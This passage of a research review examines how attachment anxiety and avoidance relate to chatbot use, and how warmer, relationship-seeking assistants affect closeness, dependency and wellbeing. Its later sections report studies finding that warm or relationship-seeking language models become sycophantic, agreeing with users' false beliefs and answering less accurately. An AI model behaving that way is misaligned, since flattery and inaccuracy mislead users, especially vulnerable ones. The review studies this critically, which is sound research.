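In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Heng and Zhang tested whether anxious people are more likely to lose control of their chatbot use. They surveyed 504 chatbot users in China, with an average age of 22.5, in March and April 2024. Attachment anxiety had a correlation of .48 with problematic use, which they measured with six items, including having tried and failed to cut down.

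Heng and Zhang proposed that anxious people become emotionally attached to the chatbot, and that this attachment leads to problematic use. When they added emotional attachment to their model as the middle step, or mediator, the coefficient linking anxiety to problematic use fell from 0.260 to 0.089, as expected if emotional attachment explains much of the link.

They also measured anthropomorphic tendency, the habit of seeing human qualities in things, with statements such as "I think AI is alive." Attachment anxiety predicted problematic use among people high in this tendency (0.171) but not among people low in it (0.006). An anxious person who regards a chatbot as software may therefore be at no special risk. This gives some reason to worry about relationship-seeking, since an assistant that claims to have feelings encourages people to see it as human. But the survey did not compare chatbots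 that behaved differently.

The mediation result is weaker than it looks. Emotional attachment and problematic use correlated at .80, so high that the two questionnaires may largely measure the same thing. If they do, adding one to a model that predicts the other will shrink the effect of almost any other predictor. Heng and Zhang also did not measure avoidance, which tends to rise with anxiety and could account for part of the link. Problematic use averaged only 2.1 out of 5, so most of these users reported few problems.

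### Why these surveys cannot establish cause

Heng and Zhang collected all their answers at one time. The other surveys in this section were also done only once, apart from a repeat test of one questionnaire. The results would look the same if chatbot use raised attachment anxiety rather than the other way round. For example, someone who spends every evening with a chatbot might neglect their partner, quarrel with them more and become more afraid of losing them. Loneliness or depression could also raise both attachment anxiety and chatbot use without either affecting the other. And because each person rates everything in one sitting, a bad week can make their answers about both partners and chatbots more negative, which would make the two sets of answers correlate.

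Adding a mediator doesn't establish the direction of cause. Correlations that fit a path from anxiety through attachment to problematic use could also fit the reverse path. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, treats such models as descriptions of associations with no demonstrated order in time. Yan assessed 22 empirical studies of reliance on conversational AI and bonds with it, and judged that 16 offered weak evidence about the direction of cause, 6 moderate and none strong. Yan made these judgements without a second rater.

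Surveys that followed the same people for months could show which change came first, but they could not show the effect of warmth unless some people used a cooler assistant for comparison. About half of the replies in Wang and colleagues' logs came from one model, GPT-4o. Anxious users might have felt just as understood by a plainer model, perhaps because what they valued was getting an answer at two in the morning.

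### Why avoidant people confide in chatbots

Research on companion apps suggests that avoidant people don't simply want distance. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Respondents came mainly from online communities for one such app, Replika. More than half talked to their companion several times a day, and 26% described it as a romantic partner. The survey measured intimacy with statements such as "My AI companion cares deeply for me."

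Lonelier users felt somewhat closer to their companions overall, but the link depended on attachment style. Among avoidant users, each extra point of loneliness on a seven-point scale went with 0.37 points more intimacy. The figure was 0.26 among users high in both avoidance and anxiety, and 0.10 among users high only in anxiety, which was not statistically significant. Among secure users, each extra point of loneliness went with 0.17 points less intimacy. The paper presents this as a finding, but it was not significant either.

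Ciriello and colleagues suggest that a companion app gives avoidant people closeness they can control, without the risks of depending on a person. The explanation is plausible, but the avoidant group had only about 28 members, and the true figure for them could lie anywhere between 0.06 and 0.69. The result also shows only that lonely avoidant users felt closer to their companions than less lonely avoidant users did, not that avoidant users felt closer than anxious users. It is also unclear who counted as avoidant. The researchers say they split the scales at the median, yet 55% of the sample scored low on both, more than such a split would normally allow.

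The seven college students interviewed by Lin and Hou, all in romantic relationships, described something similar. One avoidant student generally would not turn to a partner when emotions were strongest, but could turn to ChatGPT at any time. Another admitted that it might be a "crutch" for avoiding vulnerability. Students also liked not having to worry about hurting the listener's feelings, and some told ChatGPT things they would never tell their partners. Secure students were more likely to describe it as an extra tool. One used it to collect their thoughts and would not have let it replace conversations with a girlfriend.

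The interviewers explained the attachment styles and had students choose their own before asking about chatbots. A student who had just chosen the avoidant label may have been more inclined to describe ChatGPT as a way to avoid vulnerability.

Still, the interviews and the companion survey are consistent with the null result for avoidance in Wang and colleagues' study. Avoidant people seem to be troubled by closeness to someone who might judge them, reject them or need something back, and a chatbot does none of these unless it acts as if it did. These findings don't show whether confiding in a chatbot is good for them. A student who uses ChatGPT to work out what to tell a partner may end up closer to the partner, while one who confides in ChatGPT instead may never have the conversation, but both would look equally satisfied in a survey about the chatbot.

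### Conflicting results on trust and comfort

Wang and colleagues' finding that anxious users trust ChatGPT more contradicts earlier research. *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling* (Wu, Liew and Dorahy, 2025) describes a 2021 study in which Gillath and colleagues found that people with more attachment anxiety trusted AI less. They also found that making people feel anxious about attachment lowered their trust in AI, while making them feel more secure raised it. Because the researchers induced these feelings, this is better evidence of cause than a survey, although it concerns temporary feelings rather than a lasting trait.

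Two other surveys had different results. Wu and colleagues found no link between attachment anxiety and trust in AI counselling. In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) found that anxiously attached people had a less favourable attitude to AI in general, on a short scale that included a question about trust.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Link with attachment anxiety |
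|---|---|---|---|
| Gillath and colleagues | Not specific to chatbot users | AI such as self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis apps | Less trust |
| Yang and Oshio | 242 people recruited on Chinese social media | AI in general | Less favourable attitude (r = −.25) |
| Wu and colleagues | 239 US adults who had never used AI counselling | AI counselling | None (r = −.02) |
| Wang and colleagues | 168 frequent ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 | Accuracy of ChatGPT's information | More trust (β = 0.27) |

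The studies measured different things, and a person can believe ChatGPT's answers about history while refusing to get into a driverless car. Experience may matter too, since anxious people might start out wary of AI and come to trust a particular assistant after many conversations without being rejected. No study in the table followed people for long enough to test this.

Wu and colleagues mainly studied whether people would try AI counselling. Participants read a short article about it and then rated how likely they were to use it if they needed support. The researchers expected anxious people to be less willing, but they were slightly more willing. Each extra point of anxiety raised the odds of a higher rating by 39%. Avoidance had no significant effect.

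This is thin evidence that counselling chatbots attract anxious people. On its own, attachment anxiety barely correlated with willingness (.06). The link appeared only when the analysis controlled for age, gender and avoidance. The result therefore compares anxious people with less anxious people who are equally avoidant, but most anxious people in the sample were also fairly avoidant (the two traits correlated at .67). General trust in AI counselling predicted willingness far better (.77).

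Research on how often people use chatbots is more consistent. In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, Greenwood and Shang (2026) surveyed 361 American chatbot users in December 2025, about half of them aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54. They found no relation between attachment anxiety and frequency of use. Yang and Oshio also found none (−.04), and Wang and colleagues found none for the number of messages sent. Heavy use is therefore not a good sign of attachment anxiety for developers to rely on. If anxious people use chatbots differently, the difference is more likely to be in what they use them for.

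Unlike Wang and colleagues, Greenwood and Shang found no reliable link between attachment anxiety and taking comfort from chatbots, in either age group. They measured comfort by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "chatbots are a great source of emotional support for me". Anxious people did tend to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans, for example because they could be more open with a chatbot, but the correlation was only .15 after accounting for age group.

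The studies may disagree partly because they asked different questions. Wang and colleagues' measure of emotional engagement combined relief, feeling understood, and how easy it was to confide in ChatGPT compared with people. Greenwood and Shang measured the last of these separately. But people tended to answer all three of Wang and colleagues' questions similarly, so this can't explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues also studied frequent users, while Greenwood and Shang included anyone who had ever used a chatbot. Someone who uses a chatbot now and then to find a recipe has few chances to be comforted by it.

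Greenwood and Shang suggest that how easy a chatbot is to talk to may not match how much comfort it provides. If so, an anxious person could come to prefer confiding in a chatbot while getting no more comfort from it than anyone else does.

### Measuring attachment to AI directly

All of these studies used questionnaires about human relationships and examined how the scores related to AI. Yang and Oshio tried to measure attachment to AI itself. They adapted statements from questionnaires about partners and pets, added others based on what users told them, and tested 20 statements on 63 people. They kept seven for the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, and people rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

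Four statements measure anxiety towards AI, including one about wishing that AI's feelings for the user were as strong as the user's for it. Three measure avoidance, including "I prefer not to be too close to AI." In the main study of 242 people, answers fell into these two groups as expected. When 108 of them answered again a month later, their scores on each dimension correlated with their first scores at .69. In Jones and colleagues' study, parents' scores for attachment to other people, taken a year or more apart, correlated at .72 on average.

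The most useful result for tailoring is that the scale had little in common with human attachment. Anxiety towards AI correlated with anxiety towards people at only .17, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. For avoidance the correlation was .00, so in this sample keeping other people at a distance did not predict keeping AI at a distance. If that holds elsewhere, a developer who made an assistant more reserved for people who are avoidant with their partners would be relying on a trait that doesn't predict avoidance towards AI.

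The new scale may not measure attachment, though. Its anxiety statements are about wanting affection and commitment from AI, and Yang and Oshio acknowledge that people seldom fear that AI will abandon them, although that fear is central to attachment anxiety between humans. Most people disagreed with these statements, and the average was 2.3 out of 7. The avoidance average was higher, at 4.0, but people may prefer not to open up to AI because they worry about privacy or find the idea odd, not because closeness makes them uneasy. The sample was also fairly small and 70% female.

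### Whether such bonds are attachment

The dispute over the scale is part of a wider one about what counts as attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. In attachment theory, a person can like something and use it often without being attached to it. The usual test is whether the person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, explores more confidently because of it, and suffers when separated from it.

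Impram and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots published or posted between 2010 and 2025. They concluded that people form connections that matter to them, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction. The review does not rule out such bonds. They describe their set of studies as incomplete, and the records of their original search did not survive. Still, the review is a fair criticism of research that treats any warm feeling towards a chatbot as attachment.

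In their first pilot study, Yang and Oshio asked 56 users which roles AI played in their lives, and reported that 77% used it as a safe haven and 75% as a secure base. But the safe-haven figure depends heavily on which questions are counted. It comes mostly from the 75% who would count on AI for advice. Only 20% wanted AI with them when they were upset, which is much closer to what Bowlby meant by a safe haven. The secure-base figure seems to be a mistake. It combines two questions to which 16% and 39% answered yes, so it can't be higher than 55%.

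According to Silicon Canals, a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States found that at least a third reported some attachment-related behaviour towards chatbots. These behaviours included missing the chatbot after time away, but also using polite language, which is not relevant to attachment.

Those who defend the term "attachment" point to what chatbots can do. An article from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes AI companions as "hyper attachment objects" because they respond personally, are always available and carry little risk of rejection. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, accept that conversations with chatbots share some features of close relationships. The two sides influence each other and talk often about many things, and the chatbot can respond in ways that people find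 supportive. But Yan notes that a chatbot can perform some functions of a close relationship without mutual obligation or sacrifice. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) allows for this by defining the bond as one-way.

A one-way bond could still meet the four-part test, since an infant also gives its parents little in return for protection. The secure base is the harder requirement because it depends on what people do after they close the chat. A survey of how close users feel cannot show whether they are more ready to face a difficult conversation, apply for a job or make a friend.

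The case for addiction has a similar gap. Dolan describes problematic use as losing control of it, letting it crowd out other parts of life or continuing despite real harm. Heng and Zhang's question about failed attempts to cut down comes close to this, but a high average on a questionnaire is not a diagnosis, and *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night but still sleeps, works and sees friends as before has a habit. If they feel distressed without it and have stopped calling those friends, they are emotionally dependent on it, whether or not psychologists would call the bond attachment.

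The kind of product matters too. The Harvard article describes a study in which Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant rated theirs below their human relationships. Ciriello and colleagues' respondents had chosen an app for its company, and many had used it for months or years, so their answers are a poor guide to how an avoidant person would react if ChatGPT said it cared about them while answering a tax question.

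## Experiments that change how warm the assistant is

Experiments, unlike surveys, let researchers randomly assign people to warmer or cooler versions of an assistant and compare the results. Much of this research does not measure attachment style, so it shows only how warmth affects people on average.

### Shop and hotel chatbots in 2022

Xu, Zhang and Deng (2022), in *Enhancing customer satisfaction with chatbots*, tested warmth and attachment style together shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In three experiments in China, they compared a task-oriented customer-service chatbot with a social one. The task-oriented chatbot greeted the customer, then spoke formally and only about the purchase. The social one was informal and added compliments, good wishes and concern for the customer's feelings. In the first experiment, 142 students read a conversation about sports shoes and imagined being the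 customer. Satisfaction averaged 5.60 out of 7 with the social chatbot and 4.66 with the task-oriented one.

The other two experiments also measured attachment. In one, 185 people read a conversation about buying jeans. In the other, 147 students chatted for about five minutes with a chatbot on the website of a fictional hotel company. In both, the social style raised satisfaction more among anxious people, and avoidance made no detectable difference. If avoidant customers had found the compliments and concern intrusive, the social style should have pleased them less than it pleased others.

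Xu and colleagues conclude that a social style works for customers high in attachment anxiety and not for those low in it. But their "high" group is larger than it sounds. In the hotel experiment, the benefit was statistically significant for anyone who scored above 3.30 on anxiety, and the average score was 3.88. With a standard deviation of 1.28 and a normal distribution, about two thirds of the participants would be above that line. The regression gives the effect of the social style, in points of satisfaction, as

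effect = 0.65 + 0.48 × (anxiety − 3.88)

The gain is about 1.3 points for someone one standard deviation above the average in anxiety and almost nothing for someone one standard deviation below. The formula predicts a loss of about a quarter of a point at the lowest score in the sample, but Xu and colleagues found no significant difference among people low in anxiety. The benefit varied in size but did not reverse, so a hotel that wanted satisfied guests could use the social style with everyone.

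There are also reasons to doubt the exact figures. Xu and colleagues report identical averages, standard deviations and ranges for the jeans and hotel samples, so at least one set must be wrong. The figures fit the hotel experiment's other results, so the error is probably in the jeans experiment. Participants filled in the attachment questionnaire after seeing the chatbot, which could have influenced their answers. The two chatbots also differed in more than warmth, as hotel customers rated the social one 2.73 out of 7 for task focus and the other 5.30.

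Chatbots have changed a lot since then. Xu and colleagues describe the service chatbots of the time as barely able to learn or adapt, and the researchers closely managed the hotel conversations to keep them on the booking. A compliment from such a system during a purchase is very different from a current assistant's reply to someone whose partner has just left them.

Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether an assistant is good for someone. A customer who enjoyed booking a room has probably been well served. But a user who asks for the fifth time whether a partner is angry may be very satisfied with more reassurance, even if it keeps them seeking it. The therapists whom Daly and Mallinckrodt interviewed expected to frustrate their anxious clients more as treatment went on, which might have looked like failure in a satisfaction survey after each session.

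### Feeling understood by a chatbot

Two more recent experiments measured how close people feel to a chatbot. In the first, *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026), 163 people in Italy chatted with a language model about anything they liked. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) gives further details of the design. Each conversation lasted eight minutes, and hidden instructions gave the chatbot one of three styles. The relational version was warm, empathetic and human-like, the non-relational version was factual and avoided emotional language, and the default version had no special style.

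People felt closer to the relational chatbot than to the default or factual versions and thought it more empathetic and human-like. They also reported a greater sense of belonging after talking to it. The default version scored much like the factual one. Making that model cooler for avoidant users would therefore have changed their experience very little. Telari told Dolan that many public chatbots have since become more relational, so the same change might be more noticeable now.

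The second experiment, with 158 people, examined why warmth creates closeness. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones, adapted from an exercise psychologists use to help strangers become close. It replied in either the relational or the non-relational style. Personal questions led people to disclose more about themselves. Those who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it. The style of the chatbot's replies mattered more than how personal its questions were.

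Telari and colleagues randomised the questions and the style, so the effects of both are well supported. They did not randomise how much people disclosed or how understood they felt, so the links between those steps are less certain. For example, people who were enjoying the conversation might have both disclosed more and rated the chatbot as more responsive.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert and colleagues, 2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners did only when the researchers labelled it as human. The study compared AI with people, so it doesn't show how warm an assistant should be, but it suggests that results about warmth from a human partner may not hold once users know they are talking to software.

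The abstract of Telari and colleagues' paper reports no comparison by attachment style. Most participants were young adults, and each had one short conversation. An avoidant person might enjoy eight minutes of warmth from a stranger but tire of it within a week, while an anxious person might enjoy it more each day.

### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for four weeks. The researchers, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied how strongly an assistant sought a relationship with its users, including through humour, claims of lived experience, simulated emotion and self-disclosure.

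They controlled this behaviour by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces each word. Kirk and colleagues used AI models to write about 16,000 training examples. Each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Then they trained a further list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding it to the activations made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. They applied it at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta released in 2024:

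steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda), or dose, sets how relationship-seeking the model is. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is at its most sociable and relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used these three levels plus −0.5 and 0.5. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different doses. They perceived the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ increased, and the replies stayed coherent.

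Users can override an instruction to be friendly, so the researchers used steering, which is more complicated. They simulated users who asked the assistant to change its manner, for instance to "act more like a tool". Models that had only an instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point, although this test used stronger steering than the trial did.

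For the trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses, about 400 to each. They also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters or debates about UK policy) and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again roughly a month later.

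The main results compare the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding doses. Every outcome in the table is on a 0 to 100 scale, and every difference except the one for helpfulness is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
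| Feeling understood by it and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for advice and problems | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The comparison is with a deliberately cold assistant, so the differences from an ordinary one would probably be smaller. The steering also changed several things at once. Participants in the preliminary study rated the doses on scales from cold to warm, robot-like to human-like, and tool to friend. The trial therefore cannot separate the effects of kind wording from those of claiming to have feelings, and its results are not evidence that kind wording alone makes people sad when the conversations end.

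### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but someone can keep opening an app they enjoy less each month. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the assistant after each conversation. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, the sadness people felt when the week's conversations ended.

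People found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding models. Companies commonly train assistants on people's preferences between replies in single interactions. That method would overestimate how much users will enjoy relationship-seeking a month later.

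Wanting did not fade in the same way. Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster at higher doses. People felt less understood by the assistant over time, and this decline was also faster at higher doses. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with a healthy human relationship, in which early excitement fades but the sense of mutual understanding grows.

The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking faded. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access to the assistant, and the rise occurred with the cold models too. Some of it may have been regret that a pleasant, paid routine was ending. The steeper rise at higher doses was only just statistically significant. The trial fixed how often people talked to the assistant, so it cannot show whether those who wanted it more would have used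 it more.

Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month and sorted people into four groups.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

They treat the last group, who wanted the assistant more while liking it less, as showing signs of dependency. Relationship-seeking models produced about one extra person in this group for every 23 users. The figure was one in every 11 when people who also discussed emotional topics were compared with people who discussed politics with a cooler model. These figures are useful for comparing conditions, but "dependency" is a strong word for the group, because the classification depends on the direction of each change. Someone whose liking dipped slightly and whose sadness rose slightly could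 belong to it. Being in the group is not a diagnosis, and it falls short of emotional dependence.

In a behavioural test at the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the assistant and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking models, but it was also higher for the coldest model, so relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models did not differ overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other models. A cold reply to a goodbye seems to have hurt some people, which is a reason not to make an assistant as cold as possible for anyone.

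Engagement, attachment to the assistant, seeing it as a friend and interest in future AI companionship peaked at a moderate dose of 0.5. At the full dose of 1, people liked the assistant less and became less attached to it, possibly because claims of lived experience and strong displays of emotion seem strange in a machine. Ordinary assistants are not far from the peak. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models, the typical one released in 2025 behaved like their steered model at a dose of 0.28, and relationship-seeking had been rising since 2023. A company that made its assistant as appealing as possible could therefore end up at the dose that also creates the most attachment.

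### No lasting gain in wellbeing

Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing into one score for emotional health and another for social health. After a month, relationship-seeking had made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average benefit or harm, so there was little or no health benefit that might justify some extra sadness at the end.

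People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, by about 2.5 points out of 100. This advantage shrank over the month. A developer who judged the assistant by users' mood at the end of a chat would have seen a benefit that did not appear in the questionnaires.

Unexpectedly, people who spent the month discussing personal and emotional matters ended it with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). The emotional group was no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful. This explanation is tentative because they did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation or month-long study.

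Relationship-seeking may have affected some people's wellbeing even though there was no average effect. If it had improved the wellbeing of avoidant people and worsened that of anxious people by the same amount, the two effects could have cancelled out. Kirk and colleagues cannot rule this out because they report no measure of attachment style. They use "attachment" to mean attachment to the AI. They did record participants' demographic details and initial emotional and social health, and they classed 44% as sceptical about human-like AI and 56% as enthusiastic. But their analysis of the trial used these traits as statistical controls, to adjust for differences between people. The paper does not report whether relationship-seeking affected sceptics differently from enthusiasts, or lonely people differently from others.

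The peak at a moderate dose leaves the same question open. Suppose half of all users liked an assistant best at a dose of 0 and the other half at a dose of 1, and their liking fell off equally steeply on either side. The average would peak at 0.5, which nobody preferred, just as it would if everyone preferred 0.5. A developer might have reason to offer different doses in the first case, while a single moderate dose would be enough in the second. A 12-item attachment questionnaire at the start of the trial would have helped tell these cases apart.

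The two experiments by Xu and colleagues varied the assistant's warmth and measured participants' attachment style, but they covered only a few minutes of shopping. Newer trials, including one of voice chatbots by MIT and OpenAI and one of AI support for students, are closer to everyday emotional use.

### Warmth and accuracy

A warmer assistant may also be less accurate. In technical tests, Kirk and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, over a wider range of doses than the trial used. It rose steadily with relationship-seeking, from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Participants may therefore have liked the sociable models partly because those models agreed with them.

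In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style without changing its content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions that have a correct answer, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

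On plain questions, the warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The originals' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), published under the same title, gives the example of a question about whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

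The gap in error rates between the warm and original models depended on what users wrote about themselves. It widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness along with their question, and narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed deference towards the model. Anger and happiness had no significant effect on it. When users stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the message contained both a false belief and an emotion.

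Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the training itself had damaged the models. They trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the cold models were about as accurate as the originals or more so. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests just as often. A developer who ran only the usual tests could easily miss the problem.

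It is less clear which part of warmth was responsible. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting the replies. GPT-4o was told to preserve every fact, but also to validate feelings, offer "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and write as if to a trusted friend. The models therefore learned a friendly tone, validation and reassurance together. Reassurance may have caused most of the drop in reliability, since a model trained to comfort people may be less likely to tell them they are wrong. Researchers would have to train a separate model on each component to find out.

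All five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that companies may use more sophisticated training than theirs. They also suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but did not test this. Kirk and colleagues' sycophancy test, the closest thing to a replication, found the same tendency with a different method. But that test measured relationship-seeking, so it too leaves open whether a kind tone alone has drawbacks.

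A developer who wanted to adjust warmth for each user would probably give one model different instructions instead of training several models. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three models to be warm, accuracy also fell, but by less than after warmth training, and the effect varied between models and tasks. In the worst cases, when the user had stated a false belief, accuracy still fell by 12 to 14 points.

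Extra warmth could therefore be riskiest for the anxious users it was meant to help. In Wang and colleagues' study, people with more attachment anxiety used more negative emotional words with ChatGPT and trusted the accuracy of its information more. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this combination, because they added standard sentences to test questions instead of studying real users. But if their results carry over to real users, an assistant that became warmer whenever it detected anxiety would make more mistakes with people who were less inclined to doubt it.

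## Trials that test whether attachment style changes the benefit

The shop and hotel experiments measured how satisfied people were after a few minutes with a chatbot. Three newer trials looked at attachment and measured distress or loneliness over a week or more. Only one, a trial of an AI support program for students, found that attachment style changed how much people benefited.

Besides attachment anxiety, that trial measured anxiety symptoms, such as constant worry, which someone can have without fearing rejection at all.

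### Twelve weeks with an AI support program

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, recruited 977 university students in Israel who scored above a distress cutoff on a short questionnaire. They excluded anyone who was in therapy, took psychiatric medication or needed urgent care. They randomly assigned 329 students to an AI program called Kai, 324 to group therapy and 324 to a waitlist.

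Kai works through WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines open conversation with exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and other approaches. It also sends encouragement in the morning and a guided review of the day in the evening. Students could message it at any time, and the researchers encouraged them to message at least three times a week. The therapy groups had about 20 students each. They met with a clinical psychologist for 90 minutes a week and covered similar techniques.

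The clearest results were for anxiety symptoms, which the researchers measured with a seven-question scale that runs from 0 to 21.

| Group | At the start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |

After 12 weeks, Kai users were about 2.1 points better off than either of the other groups. But their scores fell by only 0.9 points, and the rest of the gap came from the other students getting worse. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, quotes Shoshani as saying that prolonged national stress probably influenced students' emotions. Kai may therefore have protected students from getting worse as much as it made them better. Kai users also did better than the waitlist group on depression, wellbeing and life satisfaction,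 but not on symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

### Bigger benefits for insecure students

At the start, students filled in a short attachment questionnaire and others on loneliness and social support. Shoshani and colleagues then tested whether Kai's effect varied with each score. The table shows the effect on anxiety symptoms in points, where a more negative number means a greater benefit.

| Trait | Effect at a low score | Effect at a high score |
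|---|---|---|
| Attachment anxiety | −1.55 | −2.60 |
| Attachment avoidance | −1.99 | −2.41 |
| Loneliness | −1.14 | −2.92 |
| Perceived social support | −2.65 | −2.11 |

Students benefited whether they were high or low in attachment anxiety or avoidance. The benefit differed in size but not in direction. Analyses of this kind usually define "low" and "high" as one standard deviation below and above the average. If these did, and the trend is linear, the benefit would reach zero only about four standard deviations below the average for attachment anxiety, where there is almost nobody. A university with enough places would have no reason to withhold Kai from secure students.

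These effects are also comparisons with students who did not use Kai, so a figure of −2.60 doesn't mean that anxiously attached students improved by 2.6 points. They may have improved only slightly while similar students without Kai got considerably worse.

The evidence is weaker for avoidance than for attachment anxiety. The paper gives the effect at low avoidance as −1.99, but the confidence interval, −2.26 to −1.26, is centred on −1.76, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The researchers also tested four traits against five outcomes, and about one of those 20 tests would be statistically significant by chance even if none of the traits mattered. For their main comparisons, they required a p-value below .01 to allow for the number of outcomes. The interaction with attachment anxiety meets that standard (p = .004), but the one with avoidance does not (p = .04). Neither attachment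 score changed Kai's effect on any other outcome.

The trait that matters may be loneliness rather than attachment. Loneliness changed the benefit more than either attachment score did, and it also changed the effects on depression and wellbeing. Shoshani and colleagues tested the traits one at a time, so an apparent effect of attachment could be due to loneliness. Insecurely attached students also tended to start out worse off, which gave them more room to improve. Among Kai users with similar starting symptoms, loneliness, social support and numbers of messages, neither attachment score predicted anxiety symptoms at the end.

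Attachment style made no significant difference to the effect of group therapy, so the trial does not support sending secure students to a group and insecure students to an AI. Shoshani and colleagues had suggested that secure students might do better with people than with software.

More importantly for tailoring, the trial never varied warmth. Every student in the Kai group got the same product, with its encouragement, exercises, reminders and constant availability, so the results can't show whether anxiously attached students benefited from kind wording or from being able to do a breathing exercise at midnight. Avoidant students did not do worse with a program that sent them supportive messages every day, but the program also offered a lot of practical help, which avoidant people in the research on couples often accepted more readily than comfort.

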